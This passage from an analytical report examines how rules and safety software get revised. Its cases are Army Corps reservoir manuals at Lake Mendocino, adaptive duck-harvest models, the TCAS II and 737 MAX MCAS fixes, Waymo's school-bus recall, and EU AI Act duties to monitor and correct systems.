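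A Corps regulation calls for a review of every manual at least once every ten years. GAO interviewed officials in 15 of the 38 districts, and none of those 15 documented its reviews, because staff regarded them as part of daily work. All eight regional divisions recorded when they had last revised each manual, but only one tracked whether the plan still matched what operators were doing.

Agencies sometimes did not revise their rules when conditions changed. In one district, sediment had built up behind a dam, and staff were running the reservoir 22 feet higher than the approved plan specified. They relied on handwritten notes and memory, and had not asked for permission to deviate. Their decision may have been sensible engineering, but when they retire, their successors will inherit a manual that does not match the reservoir's current conditions.

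Updating a manual is slow because a substantive change requires environmental studies, consultation with other agencies and a period of public comment. Repairs to equipment and levees also usually take priority for funding. Lost knowledge slows the work too, and one district no longer had anyone who knew why a project's manual was written as it was. Delay adds to the work because more has changed by the time someone starts. One district spent about $100,000 revising a single section, while another spent over $10 million on a plan for several projects. Nick Malasavage, the Corps official whose division oversees operations at Lake Mendocino, described manual updates as "Expensive, tedious, contentious, linear" in a 2022 presentation, *Integration of FIRO and WCMs*.

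Corps officials told GAO that age alone doesn't make a manual obsolete, because rule curves leave room for judgement and districts can get approval for temporary deviations. The Nicholas Institute at Duke University compared water levels with targets at 233 Corps reservoirs. Most met their targets consistently, 30% were borderline, and 13% had frequent and large departures, mainly because of water shortages in the Southwest. These findings give the officials' view some support, but a reservoir can meet its targets even when the targets are wrong.

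The Corps accepted GAO's criticisms. In November 2018 it issued guidance on what counts as a review and how to document one, and set up a central database showing which manuals need revision. These changes make neglected manuals easier to identify, but districts still have to find the money to revise them.

### Lake Mendocino's forecasts

At Lake Mendocino, following the rule caused a water shortage. According to CBS News' *Sonoma County declares dry water supply for Russian River area*, heavy rain fell early in the winter, and the Corps released water to make room for more, but no more came. The Corps kept releasing water as the rule required until May 2013, when the lake was half full and much of the summer's supply was gone.

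Local, state and federal agencies then formed a committee to find out whether operators could safely use weather forecasts. The goal, as Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020), in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, put it, was a more reliable water supply without less flood protection. They compared the existing rule with several forecast-based ones, first on past weather and then in actual operation, under deviations that the Corps approved from the 2019 water year onwards. (A water year starts in October of the previous calendar year.)

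Under the new rule, operators may store up to 11,650 acre-feet above the old limit during the flood season if the five-day forecast shows that it is safe. If the lake holds 75,000 acre-feet in mid-January, for example, the old manual required the Corps to release 6,600 of them whatever the forecast, but the new one lets it keep the water while the outlook is dry and release it before a big storm. The forecast has to reach five days ahead because the extra water takes two days to release and another one to three days to flow past Guerneville, a flood-prone town downstream (Talbot and Yeates, 2026, *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*).

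The gains in stored water are large for such a small change:

- In 2020, the third-driest year in a 127-year record, the lake stored 19% more water than it otherwise would have, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025).
- In April 2026 it held 84,000 acre-feet. A local water official told The Ukiah Daily Journal's *Less rain, more storage* (2026) that it would have held less than 68,000 under the old rule.

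Forecasts can't make up for a lack of rain, though. CBS News' *Lake Mendocino reservoir at capacity; will use new water release guidelines* reports that the lake shrank to about 12,500 acre-feet during the 2021 drought, even though the trial was already running.

Talbot and Yeates, who work on the programme for the Corps, estimate that the extra water at three California reservoirs is worth $124.8 million up to 2026, compared with $93.4 million spent on research. The water's value works out at about $500 for each household supplied for a year, so the total depends heavily on that price. The research money also paid for work at other sites and for better storm forecasts.

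The evidence on floods is good but more limited. In simulations of 1985–2010, a forecast-based rule raised typical year-end water storage by about a third without markedly increasing flooding downstream. Scripps reports that in actual operation, operators managed flood risk in both a wet year and a dry one. In the 2025 water year, they used forecasts to clear flood space five times. None of this evidence shows how the rule would perform in a very rare storm that forecasters miss. If such a storm has a 1% chance of arriving each year, the chance of seeing none is 77% in a 26-year record and 92% in eight years of operation.

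The designers limited the damage a missed storm could do. The lake has about 48,100 acre-feet of flood space in midwinter, and about three-quarters of it is still empty even if operators have filled as much as they are allowed to and the forecast fails completely. The cap in the sardine rule serves the same purpose.

The Corps approved the revised manual on 8 October 2025. It was the first Corps manual to formally include forecast-based operation. It also made the first change to the flood schedules in the dam's 66-year history, although the Corps had updated other parts of the manual in 1986 and 2011. The legal boundary between flood space and water supply did not change. According to the draft environmental assessment, *Coyote Valley Dam Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update*, operators keep full control over whether to use the extra space.

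Correcting this one rule curve therefore took about twelve years after water was wasted in 2013, even with a cooperative local agency, a well-funded research centre and support in Congress. The deviations let people benefit from the change for seven of those years. They also stretched the meaning of an override. According to GAO, a Corps rule required a revised manual for any deviation lasting more than three years, but the Corps kept the trial going through a series of separate approvals.

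Manuals for other dams may be updated faster, since Congress told the Corps in 2024 to include forecasts in manual updates wherever practicable. Pilot projects now cover 20 dams in California, Oregon and Washington. But the Corps recommends assessments before an update, and each takes two to four years. Sonoma Water, the local agency, expects the manual for neighbouring Lake Sonoma to be ready only by 2030. At another site, where the manual can stop reservoirs from filling even in good years, the Bureau of Reclamation expects the update to take several years and plans to rely on deviations from the manual in the meantime.

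Forecasts are most accurate in the West, where mountains and long bands of moist air produce much of the heavy rain, and are less accurate and less useful in the central and southeastern states. A study described in Maven's Notebook's *Reservoir management system could save California $150 Million every year* (2026) is therefore weak evidence of what a dam in Georgia would gain.

### Values inside the water model

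The software behind a change like the one at Lake Mendocino contains choices about whom to protect, even though the change looks purely technical. Sonoma Water runs a tool that projects the lake's level under a range of possible river flows, and uses the results to advise the Corps on how much water to release. Suppose the lake rises too high in nine of 60 projections, a risk of 15%. If the accepted risk is 10%, the tool would recommend releasing enough water to reduce the nine to six or fewer, but if it is 20%, the tool would recommend keeping all the water.

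Whoever picks that percentage is dividing risk between people who may run out of water in August and people whose homes may flood in January. Computer models for water and energy planning contain many such settings. Some are inputs, such as the priority that existing law gives to one group of water users. Others are part of the model's structure, such as a decision to count shortages but not the temperature of the river. Legislators would debate these choices in public, but people can mistake them for purely technical decisions when they are built into a model.

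One safeguard is to publish the settings and how sensitive the results are to them. Another is to let affected people help build the model, as the crab commission did. The Lake Mendocino committee had members from water, weather and fisheries agencies and from a university research centre. None specifically represented farmers or the residents of Guerneville, although elected county supervisors direct Sonoma Water. The public can comment on substantive changes to a manual, but a model's assumptions are much easier to change while the model is still being built.

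### Ducks: revising the model every year

US duck hunting regulation comes closest to textbook adaptive management. Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used competing models of the duck population to set hunting seasons, and it changes how much weight it gives each model as new data arrive.

Biologists have long disagreed about whether hunting adds to the number of ducks that die each year or mostly kills birds that would have died anyway. They have also disagreed about how sharply breeding success falls when ducks become crowded. For mallards in the middle of the continent, the Service combined two answers to each question into four models and gave the models equal weight at first.

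Each model predicts the size of the next breeding population. After the survey, every model's weight changes according to

new weight = old weight × fit / sum of (old weight × fit) over all models,

where the fit is how probable the survey result would be if that model were right.

For example, two models might start with equal weights. The first predicts 7 million mallards and the second 8 million, each with a typical error of half a million. If the survey finds 7.8 million, a result about 3.3 times as probable under the second model, that model's weight rises from 50% to 77%. The same result a year later would raise it to 92%. A computer then averages the models by weight and looks for the hunting rules that give the best long-run results. The options are a closed season or restrictive, moderate or liberal hunting.

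Biologists who disagree about whether hunting is harmful can all accept this procedure, because each side expects the data to favour its model. Chapman and colleagues report that the weights have changed significantly since the programme began. But the learning is passive, meaning that managers don't vary the seasons to find out which model is right. They have chosen liberal hunting nearly every year since the late 1990s, so there is little data on what happens under stricter rules.

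The annual update changes only the weights and leaves the objective fixed. The original objective was to maximise the long-run harvest, with the harvest given less value if mallards were expected to fall below a population goal. Managers reconsidered the objective in a separate, slower process that some of them call double-loop learning. In 2012 the United States, Canada and Mexico revised their joint waterfowl plan and added a goal of maintaining the numbers of hunters and other supporters of conservation. That raised the question of whether hunters want the largest possible harvest. On the Atlantic coast, managers stopped basing the general duck season on eastern mallards in 2019. They now use four other species and aim for 98% of the maximum long-run harvest, giving up a small part of the harvest for slightly more safety.

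Climate change is harder to handle, because the method assumes that one model is right and stays right. Suppose years of data have given one model a weight of 99%. Conditions then change so that its rival is correct, and each year's survey is 1.5 times as probable under the rival. The old model will still have more than half the weight after eleven years, because the evidence from the old climate still counts in its favour. Managers could give old evidence less weight over time, but then a couple of odd surveys would shift the weights too easily.

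The weights add up to 100% even if none of the models fits the new climate, so the least bad model can end up with nearly all the weight and look well supported. Managers would have to compare its predictions directly with the surveys to notice that all the models were failing, much as tuna scientists check for data outside their simulated range. They could also add models that include climate, but Chapman and colleagues warn that this makes the calculation harder and adds new uncertainties.

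Duck managers had a big advantage because hunters and conservationists both want plenty of ducks. On the Tallapoosa River, the managers of dam releases had to deal with competing goals. They monitored the wildlife and updated their estimates of how people valued the river's benefits, but Chapman and colleagues report that people were still arguing over how to give wildlife suitable flows and temperatures while also providing for recreation. Better data can show how many fish are lost to a release, but the people who want the release may still think it is worth the loss.

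### Adaptive plans that postpone decisions

Agencies can also promise to adjust later as a way to avoid making a decision. Murphy and Weiland (2014) write that planners overwhelmed by uncertainty about endangered species may choose adaptive management "by default". An agency can approve a project, say it will respond if the wildlife suffers, and never specify how.

The law professors J. B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman studied what happened when adaptive management plans reached US courts, beginning with *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (2010). They concluded that agencies often practise a diluted version of adaptive management, which they call "a/m-lite". Judges criticised faults such as vague objectives, a lack of thresholds for the monitoring data, and no defined action once a threshold was reached. In 2007, for example, a federal judge in California rejected a plan to protect the delta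 smelt, a small fish, from the effects of pumping water to cities and farms. Under the plan, bad readings would have led to a meeting of experts who could recommend changes, but the agencies were not required to make them.

The usual reply is that an agency can prevent this by writing enforceable triggers into the plan. For the smelt, the plan would specify a fish count, the cut in pumping that follows and the deadline for making it. The tuna commissions' rules for exceptional circumstances partly do this, especially where a default cut applies if members can't agree.

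The records partly support the reply. The EPA had a statutory deadline and people could sue the agency for missing it, so it did the reviews, though late. The Corps had a ten-year review rule that nobody enforced, and its districts couldn't show that they had followed it. But a trigger guarantees a response only to the problems its authors foresaw. A trigger based on flood damage would not have caught the mistake at Lake Mendocino, where the harm was a half-empty lake in a dry spring.

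Courts can also slow revision. Litigation was the main reason the Corps plan that cost over $10 million took more than 25 years to revise.

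## Incident records: correcting safety software after a clear error

Faults in safety software are more urgent than the low water at Lake Mendocino, where nobody died and the agencies took twelve years to change the manual. People usually agree that such faults need correcting, but somebody still has to notice the fault, find its cause, protect people in the meantime, write a fix, show that it works and install it everywhere. This took more than thirteen years for a collision-avoidance system on airliners and about two years for flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The driverless-car company Waymo changed how its cars behave around school buses in eight weeks, but the cars kept passing stopped buses afterwards.

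### TCAS: thirteen years to correct a known flaw

*Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) describes the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a computer on airliners that tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. TCAS estimates how soon each aircraft will reach its closest point. When that time falls below a threshold, typically 25–30 seconds, it tells the pilot to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one pilot climbs and the other descends. Version 7.0, which Europe made mandatory in 2000, could also reverse both instructions if the first ones weren't working.

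In some encounters, TCAS failed to reverse its advice when it needed to. Suppose aircraft A and B are converging at the same height. TCAS tells A to climb and B to descend, but a controller has just told A's pilot to descend, and the pilot obeys the controller. Both aircraft are now descending. Reversing the advice would separate them, because A is already descending and B could climb.

Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, give two reasons why version 7.0 might not do this. A's unit went on calculating as if its pilot were climbing, so it predicted a safe outcome. The logic also required a minimum height difference between the aircraft before any reversal. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a pilot briefing from Europe's air traffic organisation, gives this minimum as 100 feet, and two aircraft descending side by side may never be that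 far apart in height.

The flaw contributed to two accidents. In January 2001 two Japanese airliners nearly collided near Yaizu. In July 2002 a Tupolev and a Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Tupolev's crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb. People made mistakes in both cases, but Zeitlin and colleagues think a reversal might have prevented both.

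Analysts at EUROCONTROL had already predicted trouble with the reversal logic, which led to a monitoring effort in Europe from 2001 to 2005. Zeitlin and colleagues knew of twelve events since the end of 2000: eight in Europe, three in the United States and one in Japan. Monitoring programmes had found most of them, and every programme that looked for such events found some.

Twelve events are few for estimating a risk. The European estimate started from a single large airline, which had two events in fourteen months while flying about 423,000 hours. That is 4.7 events per million hours. With 12.5 million flight hours a year in Europe and a 0.46% chance that an event ends in a collision, the expected number is

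4.7 × 12.5 × 0.0046 ≈ 0.27 collisions a year,

or about one every four years. The 95% confidence range for the event rate is very wide. At its ends, the same calculation gives one collision a year or one every thirty years.

A second fault was in the wording of a common spoken instruction, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but the wording didn't indicate whether to speed up or slow down, and some pilots sped up. In a later study, EUROCONTROL estimated the risk from both faults at one collision every three years. According to Flight International, that was more than 25 times the tolerable rate, and EUROCONTROL expected that upgrading the whole fleet would lengthen the interval to twelve years.

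### Testing the new TCAS logic

Version 7.1 made two main changes. First, each unit now checks whether its own pilot is following its advice and, if not, predicts the aircraft's path from its actual movement. It can also reverse its advice within 100 feet. Second, "Level off, level off" replaced the ambiguous instruction.

Engineers tested the reversal logic on simulated encounters. In one set, based on European traffic, one pilot in each encounter ignored the TCAS advice. With version 7.0 on both aircraft, near-collisions were 23.1% as frequent as without TCAS, and the new logic reduced this to 20.2%. The improvement was larger in an International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) model, from 42.2% to 32.0%. In simulations of the geometry that version 7.0 handled badly, near-collisions fell by 46%.

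Chludzinski examined about 8.4 million encounters that engineers had timed to be as difficult as possible:

| Encounter | Near-collisions prevented by the upgrade | New near-collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both aircraft have TCAS, one pilot ignores it | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS, both pilots obey | 0 | 23 |

The last row shows that the upgrade slightly increased the danger for pilots who did everything right. Most of the cases where it did so involved an aircraft climbing or descending very fast, and 21 of the 23 also needed an unusual combination of equipment. Chludzinski judged the effect undesirable but no cause for alarm. Zeitlin and colleagues report that the old version would be safer overall only if pilots obeyed about 99% of the time. In recordings from the Boston area, most pilots did not respond promptly and correctly.

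The tests also stopped two mistakes from reaching aircraft. An early draft included an extra change meant to prevent unhelpful reversals, a problem seen only in simulations. The designers withdrew the change because it made encounters worse when both pilots followed the system's advice. Later, two formal descriptions of the new standard produced different advice in an encounter with more than two aircraft. Resolving that discrepancy took another round of development and testing, according to AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009).

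### Boeing's objection and the mandate

In 2010 the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed making version 7.1 compulsory, and Boeing asked it to make the upgrade optional. EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2010-03* (2010) records Boeing's objections. Boeing accepted that the reversal change was an incremental safety benefit. But it argued that "level off" could cause needlessly aggressive manoeuvres, and that pilots had misread the old instruction only in aircraft whose displays differed from those in its current models. Boeing also expected airlines to have to pay again for the next set of changes.

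EASA refused because it had found the same errors in aircraft with Boeing's type of display and thought voluntary upgrades would bring only limited gains. The simulations support the second reason. When only one of the two aircraft had the new logic, the European figure fell from 23.1% to 21.7%, about half the full improvement. If an airline paid for the upgrade, part of the safety benefit would therefore go to other airlines' passengers, and the airline would still be exposed to aircraft without the new logic.

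The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made a stronger objection, that Europe had overestimated the risk. The FAA's own analysis predicted one collision about every 21 years. It also pointed out that almost eight years had passed since Überlingen without another. If collisions happened once every three years on average, the chance of such a gap would be only about 7%, compared with 68% at one every 21 years. EASA replied that chance alone had kept several serious incidents from becoming collisions.

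This disagreement affected whether the upgrade was worth its cost, which the airline association IATA estimated at €870 million or more for half the world's fleet. If the upgrade lasts twenty years and cuts the risk to a quarter, it prevents five collisions at about €174 million each on the European estimate, but only 0.7 at about €1.2 billion each on the FAA's. Spending €174 million to prevent a collision between two full airliners is easy to justify, while €1.2 billion is much harder, though some regulators might still pay it.

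EASA kept the mandate but moved the deadline for existing aircraft from the proposed March 2014 to 1 December 2015. New aircraft had to comply from March 2012. ICAO's worldwide deadlines were 2014 for new installations and 2017 for existing ones. On the European estimate, the upgrade prevents an average of 0.25 collisions a year, so the 21-month extension could have led to up to 0.4 more collisions on average if no airline had upgraded early.

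Meanwhile, airlines kept flying with version 7.0, and the main protection was training. EASA found that earlier training had done little to reduce the number of errors.

### MCAS: the interim protection that failed

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Its main input was the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

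On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A sensor had been reading about 21 degrees too high.

The fault was diagnosed quickly, and nine days after the crash the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to their manuals on how to recognise and stop the nose-down movement. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fault would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 45-year life, or one every three years, the same rate that Europe had estimated for TCAS. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying because it expected crews who knew the procedure to cope until Boeing had new software.

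On 10 March 2019, before the software was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The crew had cut power to the motor that moved the tail, as the procedure required, but they couldn't bring the nose up by hand at high speed and later restored the power. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed on 13 March.

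The interim measure had the same weakness as TCAS training, in that it required crews to perform an unfamiliar task correctly within seconds while alarms were sounding. Experiments on how well people catch a machine's errors give little reason to expect every crew to succeed.

Boeing's revision changed both the input to MCAS and the actions it can take. MCAS now compares the two sensors and does nothing if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It moves the tail only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome that movement by pulling back on the controls. The limits on its movements still protect the aircraft if both sensors are wrong in the same way.

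Boeing announced in May 2019 that it had finished the update. In June, FAA pilots testing the aircraft in a simulator found a different fault, in which a computer failure could also move the tail and leave a crew too little time to recover. Boeing then redesigned the system so that the aircraft's two flight-control computers check each other. If regulators had ended the grounding when the first update was ready, the aircraft would have returned to service with that fault.

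The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after twenty months. Each aircraft needed the new software and some changes to its wiring before it could carry passengers again, and pilots needed simulator training.

### Waymo and school buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Combined with that feature, the new method caused cars that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that they might be in its way and drive on to clear the road while children could still be crossing.

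Waymo gave this explanation in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records what followed:

- On 22 September a car passed a bus, and Waymo's own monitoring picked it up. Waymo later determined that this was the first known case.
- In October engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause.
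- On 30 October a safety committee approved a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule.
- Between 5 and 17 November Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles.
- On 10 December it filed a recall, which for software is a formal notice of the defect and its remedy. No car had to visit a garage.

This was extremely fast by aviation standards, partly because Waymo owns every car and can update them all remotely. After the update, cars no longer put clearing the road ahead of waiting for the bus.

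The diagnosis may have been incomplete. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six cases in Atlanta since May, and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after a 5 November letter in which, according to Austin ISD (2025), Waymo gave assurances that software updates were in place. The rollout had only begun that day, so some of the five may have involved cars without the update. In one of the five, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

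Later violations had no such explanation. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported that Waymo received a twentieth citation after saying it had fixed the fault. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reported that the district's cameras had recorded at least 22 violations by 19 December. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported a total of 24 by mid-January.

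Five more violations in eight weeks is about 0.6 a week, well below the earlier 1.5, although schools were closed for part of that time. Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. That is probably true, but the update hadn't solved the problem.

One of the January violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation board, describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly on the morning of 12 January for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

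Waymo's November update couldn't have prevented this, because the software had stopped the car and the human assistant, who was meant to catch the software's mistakes, gave the wrong answer. The preliminary report doesn't explain the assistant's error. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, so it was evidently easy to ignore.

### The regulator's query

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA did so because most of the incidents it had counted came after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

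Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update. Suppose there were 1.5 violations a week during that time and 0.5 a week over the next 30 weeks of school. There would then be about 14 violations before the fix and 15 after it, so most would come after it even though the rate fell by two-thirds. To calculate the real change, outsiders would need the number of incidents and how much the cars drove near school buses. The Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing marks the totals as confidential.

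Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents suggest. In December 2025 the company reported that its cars' rate of serious-injury crashes was 91% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities, and that their rate of crashes injuring pedestrians was 92% lower. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that two independent analyses supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. Waymo also reported no collisions from the school bus fault.

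But an average over millions of miles can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. A self-driving car could cause far fewer crashes than a human driver and still be worse at waiting for children to cross. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass buses before it decided on the recall. A published comparison of that rate with Waymo's own would be much more useful here than the general crash figures.

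### Fast fixes and slow ones

| Step | TCAS II | MCAS | Waymo and school buses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Predicted by analysts; confirmed by monitoring and two accidents, 2001–2002 | First crash, October 2018 | Company monitoring, September 2025; television and school bus video |
| Diagnosis | Solution proposed by 2004 | Main cause within days; a further fault in June 2019 | October 2025, possibly incomplete |
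| Interim protection | Pilot training, with little effect | Pilot instructions, then a grounding | Waymo declined to pause at school times |
| Fix | New reversal logic and a clearer instruction | Two sensors, weaker and fewer movements, computers that check each other | Waiting for the bus takes priority over clearing the road |
| Proof | Millions of simulated encounters | Simulator and flight tests | Company's own validation, then use on the road |
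| Full deployment | December 2015 in Europe | Aircraft by aircraft, from November 2020 | 17 November 2025 |

Slow testing found faults that a fast release would have missed. It also left people exposed to the old fault for longer, unless the system was out of use during the tests.

Even a small chance of creating a new fault can make a quick fix worse than a slower, thoroughly tested one. Suppose a fault causes one violation a week. A company can release a quick fix after two weeks that has a 60% chance of working, and it needs another ten weeks to replace the fix if it fails. The expected number of violations is 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6. With a thoroughly tested fix that takes ten weeks and always works, the number is 10, so the quick fix is better. If there is also a 5% chance that the quick fix creates a new fault, which causes ten extra violations a week for ten weeks, the expected number rises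 by 5 to 11, and the quick fix is slightly worse.

A quick fix is therefore most attractive when it can't do much new harm and somebody is watching for failure. Waymo's hotfix probably met the first condition, since making a car wait longer behind a school bus is rarely dangerous. A change to TCAS doesn't meet it, because logic that helps in one encounter can cause a collision in another. Even in Waymo's case, installing the hotfix didn't prove that the problem was over.

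### When a system should stop meanwhile

Taking a system out of use removes the pressure to choose between a fast fix and a good one, but people then have to use something else. Whether to stop using it therefore depends largely on how safe the alternative is.

Switching off the faulty version of TCAS would have been a bad idea. In the European simulations, it prevented 77% of near-collisions even when one pilot ignored it, and 98% when both obeyed. Grounding the 737 MAX was different, because passengers could take other airliners with excellent safety records. The grounding was very expensive but caused no deaths. The case for it was already strong after the first crash.

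Waymo is a harder case. If its crash figures are right, withdrawing the whole service would put many passengers into cars with human drivers, who have about eleven times as many serious-injury crashes. That could easily hurt more people than the school bus fault. But Austin's school district asked only that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law, according to a copy of an article in School Transportation News. In an email, NHTSA asked whether Waymo had stopped or planned to stop operating during those hours (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo disagreed with the district's request, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

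Waymo's refusal to pause for eight hours on school days looks poorly judged, given that violations had continued after the update. Waymo would have lost a large part of its Austin business, and some riders might have moved into less safe cars. But riders could have found another way to travel for a few weeks, and a child's death can't be reversed. Keeping the cars off streets with bus stops at pick-up times might have achieved most of the benefit with less disruption.

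Waymo has restricted its service in response to other faults. For flooded roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while it was still developing the permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026). Restrictions were less successful for construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix that April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars entered lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

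Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several incidents in construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reported that Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall before its remedy was ready.

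The restrictions protected people while they lasted, but they ended on evidence that proved too weak. Before pausing a system, a company could set the conditions for resuming, such as a number of simulated and real construction zones that the cars must pass without error. The 737 MAX grounding came closer to this because a regulator, not the manufacturer, decided when the evidence was good enough. A manufacturer loses money every day its system is idle, so it is poorly suited to make that decision alone, even if it has a legal duty to correct the defect.

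### Errors that nobody reported

Incident records include only what somebody noticed and wrote down. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the tail's motor. In their written report, they mentioned faulty speed and altitude readings but not that they had switched off the motor, so the maintenance staff lacked important information that might have kept the aircraft on the ground.

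In Austin, the school bus drivers hadn't reported any Waymo cars. The district found the violations only when an incident in Georgia led it to review its bus camera video (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). NHTSA had also learned of the problem from the media. When it opened its first investigation, it considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, 2025).

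The same gap affects any count taken after a fix. Reports may rise or fall because more or fewer people are looking. A citation requires a camera to record the violation, someone to review the video, and an official to issue the ticket. The months since March 2026 also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Waymo could provide better evidence, because its own monitoring found the September 2025 case, for which nobody had issued a citation.

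## Law and official inquiries: duties to review, override and update

Waymo's school bus recall followed from a US law that requires manufacturers to disclose and correct safety defects. Under this law, the manufacturer must repair the rule in every affected car, whether or not anyone has complained. Many other laws give people only a right to appeal the result in their own case.

Suppose a faulty formula underpays 1,000 people, and 50 of them appeal and win. The other 950 still get too little, and the formula will underpay more people next year. Appeals can reveal the fault, but the formula stays the same unless somebody is required to act on them.

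### Continuing duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out a broad range of duties to review and correct "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI used for listed purposes such as hiring, running critical infrastructure and deciding who gets public benefits. Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and fewer on the deployer, such as a hospital or agency that uses it.

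Many of the rules for managing fish and rivers fall outside these duties. Setting catch limits isn't on the list, and a formula written entirely by hand, like the toy fishery's, generally doesn't count as AI under the Act. Aircraft have their own safety law. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, the European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

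*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers of the systems the Act covers to manage risk throughout a system's life, with regular review and updating. They must identify and estimate foreseeable risks, add any that appear in use, and adopt measures against them. They must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Later reviewers can use those results as a baseline, much as tuna scientists use the range of their simulations.

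*Article 72* requires providers to monitor an AI system in use, collecting and analysing data on its performance for as long as it exists, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this should let providers learn from experience and correct faults in time. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

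Under *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system also poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. But Ben Green argued that oversight duties like these don't show that people can catch the errors they are required to catch.

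These duties mainly require correcting faults. Suppose a city's care program ranks applicants by medical need, and residents later decide that people who live alone should have priority. The program still does what its designers intended and may meet every requirement of the Act, in which case Article 20 doesn't oblige anyone to change it. The city council would have to take up the new goal through ordinary politics.

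The Act also gives anyone seriously affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. An explanation may help a person appeal, but this right does not require the deployer to change the system.

A complaint to a regulator is more likely to lead to a repair. The EU's AI Office can respond to a complaint about a system it supervises by demanding information or inspecting the company. The Omnibus also lets more companies and agencies process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. One of its examples is a risk-scoring tool for public permits, whose bias might be impossible to detect without knowing which groups the applicants belong to.

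### When an update needs a fresh assessment

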